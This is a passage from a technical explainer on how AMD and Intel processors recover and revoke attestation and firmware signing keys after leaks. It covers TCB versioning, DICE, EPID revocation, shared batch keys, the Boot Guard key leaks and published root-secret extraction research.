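
AMD lets customers download certificates for version numbers above the current release, so that an urgent update doesn't have to wait for new certificates. (The specification isn't quite consistent here, as it also lists a number above the latest release as an error.) These advance certificates cover keys that no chip has derived yet, so AMD's servers must be able to derive the same keys as the chips. A theft from those servers could presumably do as much damage as extracting the root secrets of many chips.

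New firmware needs the older keys because customers don't all move at the same speed. A cloud provider may install version 4 while some customers' software still expects version 3. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, describes how AMD handles this by tracking several versions:

- The *current* version is the one now running.
- The *committed* version is the lowest that the machine will go back to. A provider can try out new firmware before committing to it.
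- The *reported* version is the one that determines the signing key. The provider may set it lower than the committed version, but not higher.
- The *launch* version is the one that was running when the customer's virtual machine started. It matters if the customer worries that older firmware tampered with the virtual machine before the update.

Powell suggests that customers check the committed version to decide whether a machine has the fixes they care about. That is reasonable until a key leaks. An attacker who has K_3 can sign a report with a reported version of 3 and a committed version of 4. The signature is valid for version 3, but the attacker chose the value in the committed version field. A customer who checks only that field makes the same mistake as with the old fixed key. The minimum has to apply to the reported version first, since it is the only one of the four versions that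 the key itself confirms.

### One key for a whole cloud provider

The VCEK identifies an individual chip, and its certificate contains that chip's hardware ID. AMD offers cloud providers an alternative, the versioned loaded endorsement key (VLEK). *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) defines it as unique to a provider and a TCB version. The VLEK certificate names the provider and leaves out the hardware ID, so customers can't use it to tell which chip they are on.

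The VLEK comes from the same type of chain, which AMD calls a hash stick. It starts from a 256-bit seed that AMD assigns to one provider for one product line, such as all of that provider's Milan processors. The provider requests its hash stick from AMD, and the chips receive it over a channel that the VCEK protects.

A leaked VLEK for version 3, like a leaked VCEK, is harmless once customers require version 4. Until then, a stolen VLEK does more damage because it works for every chip in that provider's product line, while a stolen VCEK only lets the thief impersonate one chip at old versions. The VCEK also protects the VLEK's delivery, so breaking one chip's VCEK might expose the VLEK that the other chips share.

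### Intel's TCB recovery, step by step

Intel has two confidential computing systems, SGX for individual programs (called enclaves) and TDX for whole virtual machines. Both use an extra key between the processor's fuses and the report. According to the manual for Intel's attestation library (Intel, 2025), an Intel-written enclave derives a provisioning key that depends on the fuses and the processor's current patch level. The provisioning key certifies a separate attestation key on the same machine, and the attestation key signs the reports.

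Anati (2016) explained in *TEE*, a talk about SGX updates, that a higher SVN in the firmware or hardware produces a new provisioning key through a one-way function. It also produces new sealing keys, which enclaves use to encrypt the data they save. An updated machine can still compute its older sealing keys and read its old files, but outdated firmware can't compute the newer keys. An attacker who has an old sealing key and a copy of the old files can therefore still read them after any update.

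A recovery then goes as follows:

1. Intel releases a fix and raises the SVN of the component it changes. A complete patch level, which Intel calls a TCB level, has 16 component numbers plus one for the enclave that handles the provisioning key.
2. The operator installs the fix, through the BIOS, the operating system or both.
3. The machine derives a new provisioning key. Its platform identifier doesn't depend on the patch level, as Intel notes in the guide to its certificate caching software, so Intel can still recognise the machine.
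4. The operator sends Intel the identifier and the new version numbers, and Intel returns a certificate for the new provisioning key.
5. Intel publishes new signed TCB information for each affected processor model. This is a list of TCB levels, newest first, each with a date and a status. Intel adds a new level marked "up to date" and changes the level that previously had that status to "out of date".
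6. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the certificate with the list.

The verifier compares the 17 numbers in the certificate with the levels in the list, starting at the top. The machine gets the status of the first level where each certificate number is at least as high as the level's corresponding number. If no level matches, the machine is unsupported.

Intel's documentation for its certification service includes a sample list with two levels. Both require the same 16 component numbers, but the first also requires 11 for the provisioning enclave and is up to date, while the second requires only 5 and is out of date. A machine that meets all 16 component numbers but has 10 for the provisioning enclave is out of date. A machine that has 11 but is one short on any of the 16 components matches neither level, because a machine must meet every number in a level to match it.

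The verifier reads these patch-level numbers from the certificate, not the report. The certificate matches only the provisioning key for that patch level, so compromised firmware can't raise the numbers. TDX is a partial exception because the version number of its software module, which manages the protected virtual machines, comes from the report. This is safe only if the module can't write that number or access the keys that sign it.

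TCB information also has an expiry date, which in Intel's sample is 30 days after issue. Without one, an attacker could keep showing the verifier an old list in which the vulnerable version still counts as up to date. Intel publishes the list in an early and a standard edition, usually 12 months apart, and a verifier gets the standard edition unless it asks for the early one. A machine can therefore be out of date in the early edition but still up to date in the standard one. *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a notice by Scott_R_Intel on Intel's customer forum, explains that a verifier can also ask for the list from a specific TCB recovery between the two editions.

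### What the verifier's result means

Intel's list can give a machine seven different statuses, two of which are combinations of others.

| Status | Meaning | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to date | The machine has every fix that this edition of the list enforces | Nothing |
| Configuration needed | The fixes are present, but a setting may leave the machine exposed | Changing the setting |
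| Software hardening needed | The fixes are present, but enclaves may need protections of their own | Nothing the machine's owner can install in firmware |
| Configuration and software hardening needed | Both of the above | Changing the setting removes only the first part |
| Out of date | At least one enforced fix is missing | Installing the fix |
| Out of date, configuration needed | A fix is missing and a setting may leave the machine exposed | Installing the fix and changing the setting |
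| Revoked | Intel considers the platform untrustworthy | A different TCB level, if Intel offers one |

A machine can have every patch and still not count as up to date. According to Intel's technical notes on SGX attestation, several flaws leave a machine at "configuration needed" if hyper-threading, which lets two programs share a processor core, is on. Others do the same if the integrated graphics are on, or if software can still change the processor's voltage. The owner can fix these by changing a setting, though turning off hyper-threading may reduce performance.

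The status "software hardening needed" covers flaws that the enclave's own code has to work around. Intel's service can't detect whether a particular enclave does so, so it returns the same status either way. A verifier that accepts only "up to date" would reject every machine of an affected model, including well-run ones. One that also accepts "software hardening needed" has to check for the protections another way, for instance by inspecting the enclave's source code and checking that the hash in the report matches.

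The verifier makes the final decision about whether to trust a machine. Intel's signature establishes the machine's patch level and how Intel rates it, but a bank and a video game company might reasonably treat the same status differently. Intel also suggests a grace period after a recovery, because rejecting outdated machines immediately could cut off a large share of a service's users.

### Raising the version number without a restart

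An operating system can load new microcode while a machine is running, but for a long time SGX attestation reports couldn't show the new version until the machine restarted. Intel (2021) reasonably points out that if an enclave starts under vulnerable microcode, an attacker may already have read its secrets by the time the operator loads the fix. A report with the new version number would then make the enclave look more trustworthy than it is. SGX therefore recorded the microcode version when software first used SGX after start-up, and kept reporting that version until the next restart.

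Intel then added an instruction called EUPDATESVN, which brings the recorded version up to date on a running machine. It works only when the memory reserved for enclaves is completely empty, so that nothing from the vulnerable period survives. The procedure is:

1. The operator loads the new microcode on every core.
2. System software stops anyone from using SGX.
3. It shuts down all enclaves and marks their memory as unused.
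4. It runs EUPDATESVN. The processor checks that the memory is empty, generates a new key for encrypting enclave memory that it moves elsewhere, and records the new version number.
5. The enclaves start again, and their reports now reflect the new microcode.

If any enclave memory is still in use, the instruction fails and the old number stays. The enclaves stop while the machine keeps running, so a service that depends on them still has a short interruption.

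EUPDATESVN doesn't help with fixes that work only when the BIOS loads them early in start-up. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, a table of recent flaws and their remedies, has 24 entries, four of which affect the Ice Lake family of server processors. Operators can deal with two of these at runtime, but the other two need a new BIOS. For fixes that don't need a new BIOS, an operator whose operating system doesn't support EUPDATESVN can restart the machine and load the microcode before the first enclave runs.

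Many TDX fixes replace only the software module, which a suitable hypervisor (the program that runs the virtual machines) can update without a restart. Both flaws covered by Intel's February 2026 recovery could be fixed this way.

The runtime route also depends on Intel publishing the right requirements. In May 2025, Intel's service mistakenly required a BIOS update for a flaw that a runtime update could fix. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, Scott_R_Intel attributed the mistake to an oversight in the implementation. Because of the mistake, correctly patched machines could fail attestation with verifiers that used the early edition of the list, though this is a safer error than accepting vulnerable machines.

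### Storing or discarding the platform's root keys

Intel has to know the public half of a new provisioning key to certify it. For a machine with one processor, Intel can work this out without the owner registering the machine. A server with several processors has its own platform root keys, which the owner sends to Intel in a file called a platform manifest. Intel then stores or discards these keys, depending on how the owner first registers the server.

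If the owner registers directly with Intel's registration service, Intel stores the root keys. After each later recovery, Intel can derive the new public key, and the owner only has to request the certificate. If the owner instead sends the manifest with a certificate request, Intel derives the public key and immediately discards the root keys. The owner can't switch to direct registration afterwards. Each certificate has a flag showing which arrangement applies.

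If Intel discards the keys, nobody can steal them from it, but the owner has to supply an updated manifest for each server at the next recovery. Until then, Intel's service can't issue a certificate for the new level, so a server may have the patch but be unable to prove it. An owner with a few servers may hardly notice the extra step, but a cloud company with many thousands needs to automate it.

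Intel's older systems required the machine to do more. In the scheme Anati described, a processor with a new firmware SVN had to register a new key pair with Intel's provisioning server. Intel's *TCB Recovery Flow* describes a similar process for the management engine, a separate security processor in Intel-based computers. New firmware with a higher SVN moves the computer into a different group of attestation keys, and a background program obtains the new key automatically. A machine that couldn't reach Intel presumably had to wait for its new key.

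### DICE and keys derived from the code itself

AMD and Intel derive keys from version numbers. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), an industry standard from the Trusted Computing Group, derives them from a hash of the firmware, as in the earlier formula for Caliptra. Shen and Qin compare AMD's scheme to DICE because both are meant to keep the root secret inside the boot ROM.

In the earlier example, version 3 would receive HMAC(s, hash of version 3) and version 4 would receive HMAC(s, hash of version 4). An attacker who steals the first value can't compute the second, so recovery works as before. But the keys have no order, so version 4 can't compute version 3's key either, and even correcting a spelling mistake in the firmware produces a new key.

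| | Hash chain | DICE |
|---|---|---|
| What changes the key | A higher version number | Any change to the code |
| Can new firmware compute old keys? | Yes | No |
| Limit on the number of versions | N, fixed at manufacture | None |
| What the verifier needs | A minimum for each component | A list of acceptable hashes, or a version number that an earlier stage has certified |

DICE prevents one possible manufacturer mistake. Several releases often share an SVN, so if AMD fixed a key-leaking bug without raising the SVN, the fixed firmware would receive the same key the attacker already had. With DICE, any change to the code changes the key, so the fixed firmware would receive a new one.

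One disadvantage is that if the firmware encrypts data with a key from this chain, the owner has to move the data to a new key before each update, because the new firmware can't recover the old key. The verifier's rule is also harder to maintain. A rule of "version 4 or higher" automatically covers version 5, but a list of hashes needs a new entry for every release, and somebody has to remember to remove the entries for vulnerable releases.

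A manufacturer can't certify a DICE key in advance, since the key depends on code that doesn't exist yet. Usually the manufacturer certifies the chip's identity once, and each stage then signs a certificate for the next stage's key, including the hash of its code. This saves the manufacturer from issuing a certificate for every chip and version, but an attacker who takes over a stage that signs certificates can certify a false hash for whatever comes after it.

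The patch therefore has to replace the stage whose secret was stolen. Suppose the boot ROM starts a loader, the loader starts the main firmware, and an attacker has stolen the loader's secret. If the manufacturer updates only the main firmware, its key changes, but the attacker can hash the new firmware and compute the new key from the stolen secret. Replacing the loader prevents this because the new loader's secret comes from the boot ROM, which the attacker hasn't compromised.

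## Revoking leaked attestation and signing keys

A new patch level makes stolen keys useless if the attacker took them from old firmware. It doesn't help when the key comes from a fully patched machine, because rejecting the current patch level would reject every other fully patched machine too. Verifiers have to reject only the leaked key, which works only if someone notices the leak and every verifier learns about it.

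### A signed list of withdrawn certificates

To revoke a certificate, the issuer adds the certificate's serial number to a certificate revocation list, then signs and publishes the list. The signature prevents an attacker from deleting an entry. A verifier checks the signatures on an attestation report and then looks for each certificate's serial number in the list. Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* describes two such lists, one from each of the Intel authorities that certify machines' provisioning keys.

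Verifiers usually save a copy of the revocation list instead of downloading it for every report. Suppose a verifier downloads a list on 1 November and keeps it for 30 days, and Intel adds a stolen key on 2 November. The verifier will accept that key for another 29 days, without reporting an error, because the old list still has a valid signature. A shorter lifetime reduces this delay, but an outage at the issuer can then quickly stop the verifier from working.

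The TEE.fail attack, disclosed in October 2025, was a test of Intel's lists. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment to observe the memory traffic of a server whose status was "up to date" and recover its provisioning key. With that key, they could certify as many attestation keys as they liked and sign reports for software running with no protection.

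They also built a bot that used a genuine Intel key to create false attestations automatically. Intel updated its revocation lists and told verifiers to make sure their copy dated from after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November, 12 days after the disclosure. Anyone with the new list would reject the bot's reports. But the bot came with a sample verification tool that contained a saved copy of the old list, and Intel warned that this tool would still accept the reports.

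Revoking the key that the bot used didn't fix the flaw. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode can't change the part of the processor that encrypts memory. In its announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel also repeated that its technology isn't meant to withstand physical attacks of this type. As the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out, the flaw lasts as long as the hardware. Someone with another affected server can therefore extract another key, which Intel would also have to revoke.

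It may also be unclear which key to revoke. Chuang and colleagues could present the attestation of an Nvidia GPU in another computer as if the GPU were in their own. They had not stolen Nvidia's key, so revoking it would only have harmed the GPU's owner. The weakness was in the Intel attestation that was supposed to show the GPU belonged to a protected machine.

A verifier that refreshes its revocation list on time can still miss an entry if the list's publisher has not added it. In July 2024, Microsoft banned some software that could bypass Secure Boot on PCs, but the UEFI Forum, an industry body, did not add the ban to its own list, which other suppliers used. Devices that relied on the Forum's list went without the ban for about six months, according to Matrosov and Pagani (2025) in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*. Microsoft's list has since become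 the common source.

### Revoking a device that nobody can identify

Revoking certificates by serial number works because each certificate identifies one machine. Identifying machines this way is bad for privacy, since every service that checks the certificate can recognise the machine when it returns. Intel designed Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) to avoid this, and SGX has used it for attestation. Manufacturers have put EPID in billions of chips, according to *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation* (Jeudy and Sanders, 2026).

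EPID is a group signature scheme in which many devices share one public key and each has its own private key. A verifier can confirm that some member of the group signed a report, but neither the verifier nor the issuer can tell which one.

Direct anonymous attestation, an earlier scheme, had the same property, but Brickell and Li (2007) explain in *Enhanced Privacy ID* that verifiers could revoke a stolen, fully anonymous key only if the thief published it. EPID added a way to revoke a device using one of its signatures.

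Both methods depend on a small part of each signature. Let f be a secret number in the device's private key. For every signature, the device picks a fresh random base B and computes

K = B^f

The device includes B and K in the signature, with a proof that the issuer certified its secret f. K is calculated from B and f in a mathematical group where recovering f from K is infeasible. Since B changes with each signature, nobody without f can tell whether two signatures came from the same device.

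If a private key f has leaked, the issuer adds it to a list. For each new signature, the verifier raises B to the power of every listed f and checks whether any result equals K. If one does, someone used that leaked key to make the signature.

If the issuer has only a suspicious signature, it lists that signature's base and result, B₁ and K₁. Each time a device in the group signs, it must then prove, without revealing its own f, that f does not turn B₁ into K₁. The device that made the listed signature can't prove this, so it can no longer sign.

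The second method costs much more. Brickell and Li, in *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation*, count the work in exponentiations, the operation that produces K from B and f:

| | Leaked private key on the list | Past signature on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work for the verifier, per entry | 1 exponentiation | 2, or 1 with a faster proof |
| Extra work for the device, per entry | None | 3, or 2 with the faster proof |
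| Can the verifier recheck old signatures against a newer list? | Yes | No |

When the revocation lists are empty, a device needs four exponentiations to sign, and the verifier needs three plus one other slow operation. If the issuer lists 1,000 leaked private keys, the verifier needs 1,003 exponentiations and the device's work doesn't change. If it lists 1,000 past signatures instead, the verifier needs 2,003 and every honest device in the group needs 3,004 for each signature. Brickell and Li accepted this extra work because they expected revocation to be rare.

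The issuer therefore tries to keep the list of signatures short. According to Intel's *In-Depth Explanation of Revocation*, the issuer first checks whether an already revoked key made the suspicious signature. If so, it adds nothing. If the private key behind a listed signature leaks later, the issuer moves the device to the list of revoked private keys, which takes less computation to check. When signing becomes too slow, the issuer may revoke the whole group and give its members new keys in another group.

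The last row of the table matters after a theft. If a stolen private key appears online, a verifier can search its records for every report that the key signed, which also removes the anonymity of the device's honest owner. If the issuer knows only one of the thief's signatures, the verifier can't search its records this way, because the older signatures contain no proof about that signature.

A verifier can also keep a private blacklist without asking the issuer. The device uses a base agreed with that verifier instead of a random one, so all its signatures to that verifier have the same K. This avoids the computationally heavy proofs, but the device is no longer anonymous to that verifier. Verifiers with a different base can't use the blacklist.

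### Keys that nobody reports

All of these lists depend on someone recognising that a key has leaked or that a report is false. The TEE.fail bot was easy to recognise because its creators wanted people to know about it, but a thief could sign reports with a stolen key without alerting anyone.

Brickell and Li describe a harder case, in which an attacker steals an EPID key but never publishes it. The attacker uses it to obtain a key for protected films from a server, then puts the film key into a program for copying discs. Investigators extract the film key from the program and look up which signature the server accepted when it issued that key. The issuer can then revoke the signature. This works because the program was public and the server had recorded which signature it accepted for the film key. Someone who used the film key only at home would probably never appear on a revocation list.

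In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on SGX, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues extracted attestation keys from vulnerable machines and built an emulator that ran protected programs outside SGX while still passing attestation. They used the keys to study a commercial Blu-ray player, then told its maker and Intel. If they had said nothing, EPID's unlinkable mode would have made it hard to trace the keys from the signatures.

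An attacker may also steal a key long before using it to sign a false report. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a question on Intel's customer forum, Elod raises the case of second-hand processors whose keys a previous owner could have taken months or years earlier. Even if the new owner keeps the machine locked away and installs every patch, the previous owner could still sign reports that appear to come from it.

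Ordinary certificates give verifiers slightly more evidence of a leaked key than EPID does. For example, if reports from one machine arrive from two countries within a minute, something is probably wrong. But a careful thief can avoid such obvious signs.

Chuang and colleagues suggest that the verifier list the processors it knows are in physically secure places and refuse to give secrets to any others. A key from an unlisted processor is then useless to a thief, even if nobody knows about the theft. But someone has to establish where each processor is, and the verifier would still accept a key that a thief copied before the processor reached its secure location.

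### One key for 100,000 devices

A simpler way to protect privacy is to give many devices the same attestation key. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for passwordless login, takes this approach with security keys, the small devices people use to sign in to websites. Its protocols require at least 100,000 devices to share each attestation key.

Suppose an attacker extracts the attestation key from one device in a batch of 100,000 that all have the same certificate. The verifier can't distinguish that device from the others, so it must either revoke the certificate and reject the other 99,999 devices too, or accept any fake device the attacker makes.

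For a manufacturer that sells ten million devices, the options look like this:

| Devices per attestation key | Attestation keys in total | Innocent devices rejected by one revocation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000,000 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 99,999 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 | 9,999,999 |

If each batch of 100,000 devices shared a key, an attacker who extracted the key from one device in each of 100 batches would force the manufacturer to either revoke all ten million devices or accept fakes. The same attack would compromise only 100 devices if each had its own key.

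The figure of 100,000 is a minimum meant to protect privacy. In a discussion of the web login standard, Ackermann (2019) proposed that batches should also be small enough to limit how many users a compromise affects. Lindemann (2019) argued for an upper limit, perhaps in the millions, because a key shared by more devices is a more attractive target. Some manufacturers did not meet the minimum. *Security Keys*, a page from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, lists older models of three products in which every device had its own certificate. Those certificates would be easy to revoke individually, but they also let websites track the devices' owners.

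Revoking a leaked attestation key does fairly limited harm to innocent owners of security keys. Websites normally check attestation only when someone registers a new device, so people who registered before the revocation can usually still log in.

Android phones use attestation more often, and their shared keys have leaked. Google (2019) explained that manufacturers of phones with Android 8.0 or later had to install a batch key from Google at the factory. Each certificate contained the address of an ordinary revocation list, but Google found that system too inflexible and set out to replace it. Google now publishes a status list with the serial numbers of revoked certificates and the reason for each revocation. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*, a guide for developers who check these attestations, warns that revoking a shared key makes many legitimate phones fail the check.

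Google has since moved newer phones to individual keys. A phone generates its own key pair at the factory, and the manufacturer sends the public half to Google. Google then issues the phone a series of short-lived certificates, according to Android Police. If one of these leaks, it soon expires, so even a verifier that never downloads a revocation list will stop accepting it.

Older phones still have factory keys that can't rotate, according to Bayton, a website about managing Android devices. Google also introduced a new root certificate in 2026. Verifiers had to add it by 10 April or they would start rejecting most modern phones, even though nothing was wrong with the phones.

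### Signing keys that the chip has to reject

Verifiers can stop accepting a leaked attestation key without changing anything on the device. But when a manufacturer's firmware signing key leaks, the chip itself has to stop accepting it. If the chip's fuses hold the hash of only one key and have no room for another, the chip can never stop accepting the leaked key.

Spare key slots, like those in Caliptra, let a manufacturer replace a leaked signing key. Suppose a chip's fuses hold the hashes of four public keys, with an extra fuse for each to mark it as withdrawn. If the first private key leaks, the manufacturer signs new firmware with the second, waits until the device has installed it, and then burns the fuse that withdraws the first. The manufacturer can do this three times before it has no spare keys left. It must also store the four private keys separately, or a single break-in may expose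 them all.

Intel's Boot Guard, which checks the first part of a PC's firmware before it runs, shows what happens without a usable spare. It has a chain of checks:

1. The chipset's fuses hold the hash of the PC manufacturer's root public key.
2. The root key signs a document containing the hash of a second public key.
3. The second key signs another document, which contains the hash of the first block of firmware.

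If only the second key leaks, the manufacturer can use the root key to approve a replacement but must still stop attackers from restoring the old document. If the root key leaks, an attacker can approve any second key and any firmware.

In 2023, a ransomware group broke into the computer maker MSI and demanded $4 million. MSI did not pay, and the group began publishing what it had stolen. The security company Binarly found private keys for both levels of Boot Guard in the data, as well as keys for signing MSI's firmware images. Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* gives the totals as 116 products for Boot Guard and 57 for firmware images. (Binarly's own article has 166 for Boot Guard, possibly a misprint.)

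MSI told users to download firmware only from its official website. This can help them avoid malicious downloads, but it doesn't change which keys their machines accept. Intel told Dark Reading that it was investigating (*Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years*). Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) warned that revoking such a leaked key could take years or be impossible by design.

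The machines still had the problem more than two years later. In October 2025, Matrosov and Pagani of Binarly explained that leaked Boot Guard keys stay dangerous because nobody can change the hash in the hardware. Neither MSI nor Intel appears to have announced a way to retire the keys on machines already sold. MSI can put a different key in new models, but that does not protect the old ones.

Binarly also found another key from the MSI leak, which gives access to debugging functions, on devices from HP, Lenovo and three smaller companies. An earlier leak, in 2022, exposed Boot Guard keys from a Lenovo supplier that also worked on Intel and Supermicro devices. When companies share keys like this, the company that lost the key can't repair all the machines that accept it.

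Another leak followed in 2025. Clevo, which makes laptops for other brands, had included its Boot Guard private keys in a firmware update package that anyone could download. Binarly's *Boot Guard cannot be trusted on multiple Clevo-based devices* (2025) lists 15 firmware images that rely on the leaked keys, the newest from February 2025. Clevo reportedly removed the package. But in its notice *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025), CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, records no public steps by Clevo to repair the laptops.

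To use one of these keys, an attacker must be able to write to the machine's flash memory, either through physical access or a second flaw. The leak is therefore less serious for an owner who keeps strangers away from the machine, but an owner who wants to run altered firmware already has the access needed.

A similar leak, PKfail, had a better outcome because the key was in rewritable storage. Secure Boot, which starts after Boot Guard, depends on a platform key in the motherboard's firmware. Many manufacturers had shipped products with test keys labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and the private half of one was public on GitHub for about six months in 2023. Matrosov and Pagani found test keys in 10% of 80,000 firmware images from the previous ten years. Manufacturers could replace the key with a firmware update, and in 2025, after Binarly had publicised the problem in 2024, the two researchers found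 almost no affected firmware. Their count covers firmware images, so machines whose owners haven't updated may still have the old key.

### When the algorithm itself fails

Someone who found a practical way to forge signatures in a given algorithm could sign as any manufacturer that used it, without stealing a key. They could also forge revocation lists if the issuer signed them with the same algorithm.

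Whether a chip can recover depends on where its checking code is stored. AMD could replace the faulty hash in its microcode loader because the checking routine could be updated. A boot ROM that can check only RSA signatures can't be updated to check another type.

Spare key slots help only briefly in this case. If the fuses hold hashes of the public keys, attackers can't start work on a spare key until the manufacturer reveals it. The manufacturer has to do that with the first firmware it signs using that key, and from then on the spare is as exposed as the key it replaced.

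RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number into two primes, and researchers measure progress on a series of challenge numbers. The records of 2026 are still well below the key sizes that firmware uses. Gudipati (2026) reports in *50286...78379 (130-digits)* that Eric Lu factored RSA-260 on 3 September, breaking a record that had stood since February 2020. RSA-260 has 862 bits, while the root key in Clevo's leaked Boot Guard set has 3,072.

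The difference in security is larger than the key lengths suggest. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that an 862-bit key has about 74 bits of security, so breaking it takes roughly as much work as trying 2^74 keys of an ordinary cipher. A 3,072-bit key has about 128 bits, so breaking it should take about 2^54 (18 quadrillion) times as much work. This estimate assumes known methods on ordinary computers. A much better method could appear without the warning of gradually larger factoring records.

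A large quantum computer would provide such a method, for both RSA and the elliptic-curve signatures that many chips use. In a white paper on strengthening Boot Guard, Intel (2024) cited estimates that quantum computers might break or weaken current algorithms by about 2030. Intel has added support for Leighton-Micali signatures (LMS), which depend only on a hash function.

An LMS key is a large set of one-time keys combined under a single public key. Using any of them twice could let an attacker forge signatures, so the signer must keep a reliable record of those it has used. The one-time keys also run out. A set of 1,024 would last a manufacturer less than two years if it signed monthly updates for 50 products, while a set of 32,768 would last more than 54 years. Intel checked that the signature limit was high enough for Boot Guard. LMS suits firmware because manufacturers sign it fairly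 rarely and can do so in one controlled place.

Anonymous attestation is harder to convert to post-quantum cryptography. Jeudy and Sanders cite a recent post-quantum version of EPID in which a signature is about 11.8 megabytes and takes almost 90 seconds to generate when the revocation list has 1,000 entries. Their own design produces smaller signatures and avoids most of the computationally demanding proofs, but signature size still grows with the revocation list.

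For machines with a key hash already in silicon, Intel recommends an optional hybrid of an LMS signature and an RSA or elliptic-curve one for as long as manufacturers need compatibility with older systems. The hybrid protects against forgery only if the device requires both signatures. A chip whose boot ROM can check only RSA will ignore the LMS signature, so anyone who can forge an RSA signature can still make the chip accept their firmware.

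## When a chip's permanent secret leaks

After a security update, AMD and Intel processors sign with a new attestation key, but they compute it from the same root secret in the fuses. Someone who has copied that secret can compute the new key on any computer, so another update doesn't lock them out.

In the earlier example with versions up to 8, an attacker who has the root secret s can compute K_4 by hashing s four times and K_5 by hashing it three times, even before the manufacturer has written version 5. When version 5 comes out and customers start to demand it, the attacker can already sign as version 5.

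On AMD's Milan processors, a laptop can derive any key from the leaked secret in milliseconds. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs the full calculation, which has room for eight version numbers. Each needs at most 256 hashes, so a key takes about 2,000 hashes at most. AMD's certificate service then supplies the matching certificate to anyone who provides the chip's ID and the version numbers.

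Deriving keys from a hash of the firmware, as DICE does, would only delay the attacker, who could compute the new key as soon as they had a copy of the new release.

Impersonating that one chip is enough to deceive any customer who accepts reports from every genuine processor with a recent patch level.

### Two breaks of AMD's root secret

Buhren led both the 2019 study of Naples and the 2021 attack, which required physical access. The team briefly disturbed the processor's supply voltage during start-up, which made the boot ROM accept firmware that AMD had not signed. The equipment cost about $42. Preparing a Milan system took less than four hours, and the attack then succeeded after 46.5 minutes on average. It also worked on the Naples and Rome generations.

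Buhren and colleagues extracted the fixed attestation key, which AMD's older system uses, from all three processors. They also defeated the versioned keys on Milan. The boot ROM selects a key by the version number in the firmware's header, and the team could set this number to any value. They set it to 255, the highest, and from the result they could compute Milan's signing keys for every combination of versions.

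AMD said the work had little real-world importance because it required physical access to a server, according to TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely*. Buhren replied that nobody had to tamper with machines in the data centre, according to Windows Central's *AMD and researchers spar over shocking attack's real-world dangers*. Buhren's point matters more to customers, because the processor the attacker has to handle can be one they bought themselves. With its key, a dishonest administrator at a cloud company could pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one without opening any of the company's servers.

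AMD has kept to this position. In 2023, when a related attack appeared, the company told Tom's Hardware it was developing hardware protections for future products. It declined to provide mitigations for TEE.fail because AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) treats physical attacks as out of scope.

That argument doesn't cover the attack Shen and Qin published in 2026, because the attack uses only software. They needed administrator control of a Milan server and the ability to rewrite its flash chip, which a server's remote management controller may allow.

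The attack has two stages. One exploits a boot ROM flaw, which AMD announced in 2021, to run the attacker's own code on the security processor. AMD had responded to the flaw by raising the bootloader's security version number and ending distribution of encrypted firmware, which an attacker needs to exploit the flaw. Milan has no rollback protection for its bootloader, so an attacker could still reinstall the old firmware, but the boot ROM would then provide only the key for the lowest version. Shen and Qin consider this a sound fix for that flaw alone.

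The other stage defeats the fix, because Milan prevents software from reading the fuses that hold the root secret but not from writing to them. Shen and Qin could work out the secret by changing the fuses and checking whether the signing key changed. Alternatively, they could burn in the hash of their own public key in place of AMD's, so that the chip would accept their firmware with a version number of 255.

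Shen and Qin reported the fuse attack to AMD on 8 April 2026. Three weeks later, AMD replied that no action seemed necessary because the attack depended on the older flaw. AMD's public notice about the first stage, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, describes that stage as a legacy attack that is impossible on firmware from late 2021 onwards. This answer is weak because the attacker chooses which firmware to install. The 2021 fix depended on code running on old firmware never being able to obtain the newer keys, and the fuse attack makes that possible.

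AMD's next two generations, Zen 4 and Zen 5, check a hash of the firmware after decrypting it, so the boot ROM stage of the attack doesn't work on them. Shen and Qin tried the fuse stage only on Milan, so it is unclear whether the newer chips protect their fuses better. Shen and Qin recommend that future designs block writes to the secret's fuses, enforce error checks on them and remove the option to install another public key. Milan already has fuses that can turn on the error checks and withdraw a custom key, so AMD might be able to protect some chips it has already sold, though Shen and Qin did not test this. They propose no way to replace a root secret that has leaked.

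### Intel's encrypted fuse keys

On 26 August 2024, Mark Ermolov of the security company Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted two root keys from an Intel processor with SGX, one for attestation and one for sealing (encrypting saved data). According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, the key that Intel certifies for attestation derives from these two.

The keys he had extracted were still encrypted. As Lauverjat explains in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw*, the fuses contain

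fuse value = AES(global wrapping key, root key)

Each chip has its own root keys, but the global wrapping key is built into the circuitry and is the same in every chip made from one mask, the master pattern for printing circuits onto silicon. Ermolov and Intel agreed that he could not use what he had found without the wrapping key. Intel (2024) added that the researchers had physical access to machines that lacked updates and had the wrong factory settings. Intel named only two affected processor families with SGX, Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh.

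Lauverjat's main concern was that complete recovery was impossible. Nobody can change the fuse keys, so an attacker who copied the encrypted values before the owner installed Intel's fixes would keep them forever. Security would then depend on the wrapping key alone. He thought reading that key out of the circuitry would cost far more than reading fuses, and that a software flaw was the more realistic danger.

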